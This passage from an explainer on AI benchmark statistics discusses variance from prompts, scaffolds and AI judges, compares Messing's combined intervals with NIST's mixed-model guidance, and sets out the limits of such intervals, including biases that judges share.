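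Messing did this 200 times for the ideology ratings. The estimated prompt variance was zero, but its 95% interval reached 0.018, which is a standard deviation of 0.13 on the five-point scale. The standard error from the 150 responses was less than 0.1, so 54,000 judgments were not enough to rule out that changing the prompt matters more than changing the responses. When the estimate is zero, the evaluator should also simulate data with a plausible larger value, because data simulated from zero contain no prompt effect.

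For deliberate choices, the sensitivity table in step 8 might look like this for the 1,000-item benchmark with five prompts:

| Setup | Score | 95% interval for items and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Main setup | 67% | 64–70% |
| Temperature 0 instead of 1 | 66% | 63–69% |
| Ten times the token budget | 73% | 70–76% |

Averaging these rows would produce a score that doesn't correspond to any actual setup. The third row is evidence of weak elicitation, which is a reason to raise only the upper end of the interval.

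In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing instead treats scaffolds as prompt variants. The data cover 17 models and six scaffolds, and differences in how well particular models and scaffolds work together had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals include only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also include variation between scaffolds, they overlap for all 16 pairs. Treating scaffolds this way is reasonable for a claim about how models perform with whichever scaffold a user has, but for a claim about a model's best performance, it treats weak and strong scaffolds as equally relevant.

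### How this compares with NIST's guidance

The terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy come from the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report also recommends that evaluators state the quantity they are estimating and model the variance explicitly. It favours generalized linear mixed models, which predict the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Keller and colleagues tested this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

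These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions. This result doesn't conflict with Messing's, whose intervals are wider than the usual ones. NIST's model makes better use of the data on items and runs, but according to Messing's comparison of the methods, it has no component for prompts, so its intervals still include only item uncertainty.

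NIST separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which helps evaluators choose a design. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, results varied more from question to question, while on logical fallacies they varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated runs would help an evaluator more on the fallacies than on the tables.

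Evaluators can extend the same type of statistical model to cover judges. AISI uses Bayesian versions to score AI models and assess the automatic graders at the same time.

NIST has also drafted more general guidance on setting objectives for benchmark evaluations, running them and reporting the results. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March 31, 2026, and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary.

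### Limits of the combined interval

Few evaluators will test more than five prompts or judges, so the width of the interval is itself uncertain. An observed standard deviation of 2 points across five prompts is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points, even if each prompt's average is known exactly. With three prompts, the range is 1.0 to 12.6 points.

The method measures disagreement between judges, so it cannot detect a bias they share. If every judge prefers longer answers, they will agree with one another and the interval will be narrow. Judges from the same developer may add little independent information. After adjusting for how judges use the scale, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them.

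Human ratings can reveal some errors that AI judges share. Messing compared AI judges with nine people on 50 responses about state institutions. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised the AI judges' agreement with the human majority from 76.3% to 80.2%, so most of their errors remained. Agreement was 100% for the third of responses on which the AI verdicts varied least and 55% for the third on which they varied most. An evaluator with little time for human review should start with the responses on which AI verdicts vary most.

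The shares of variance also depend on the scale. In the safety data, item-by-judge disagreement was the largest component on both scales Messing used, but its share was 44% on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A share of variance therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale.

Finally, the interval assumes that the items are a fair sample of the capability or behaviour being tested. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech. Using more prompts and judges would make the test's score more precise, but wouldn't show how the model responds to coded hate speech.
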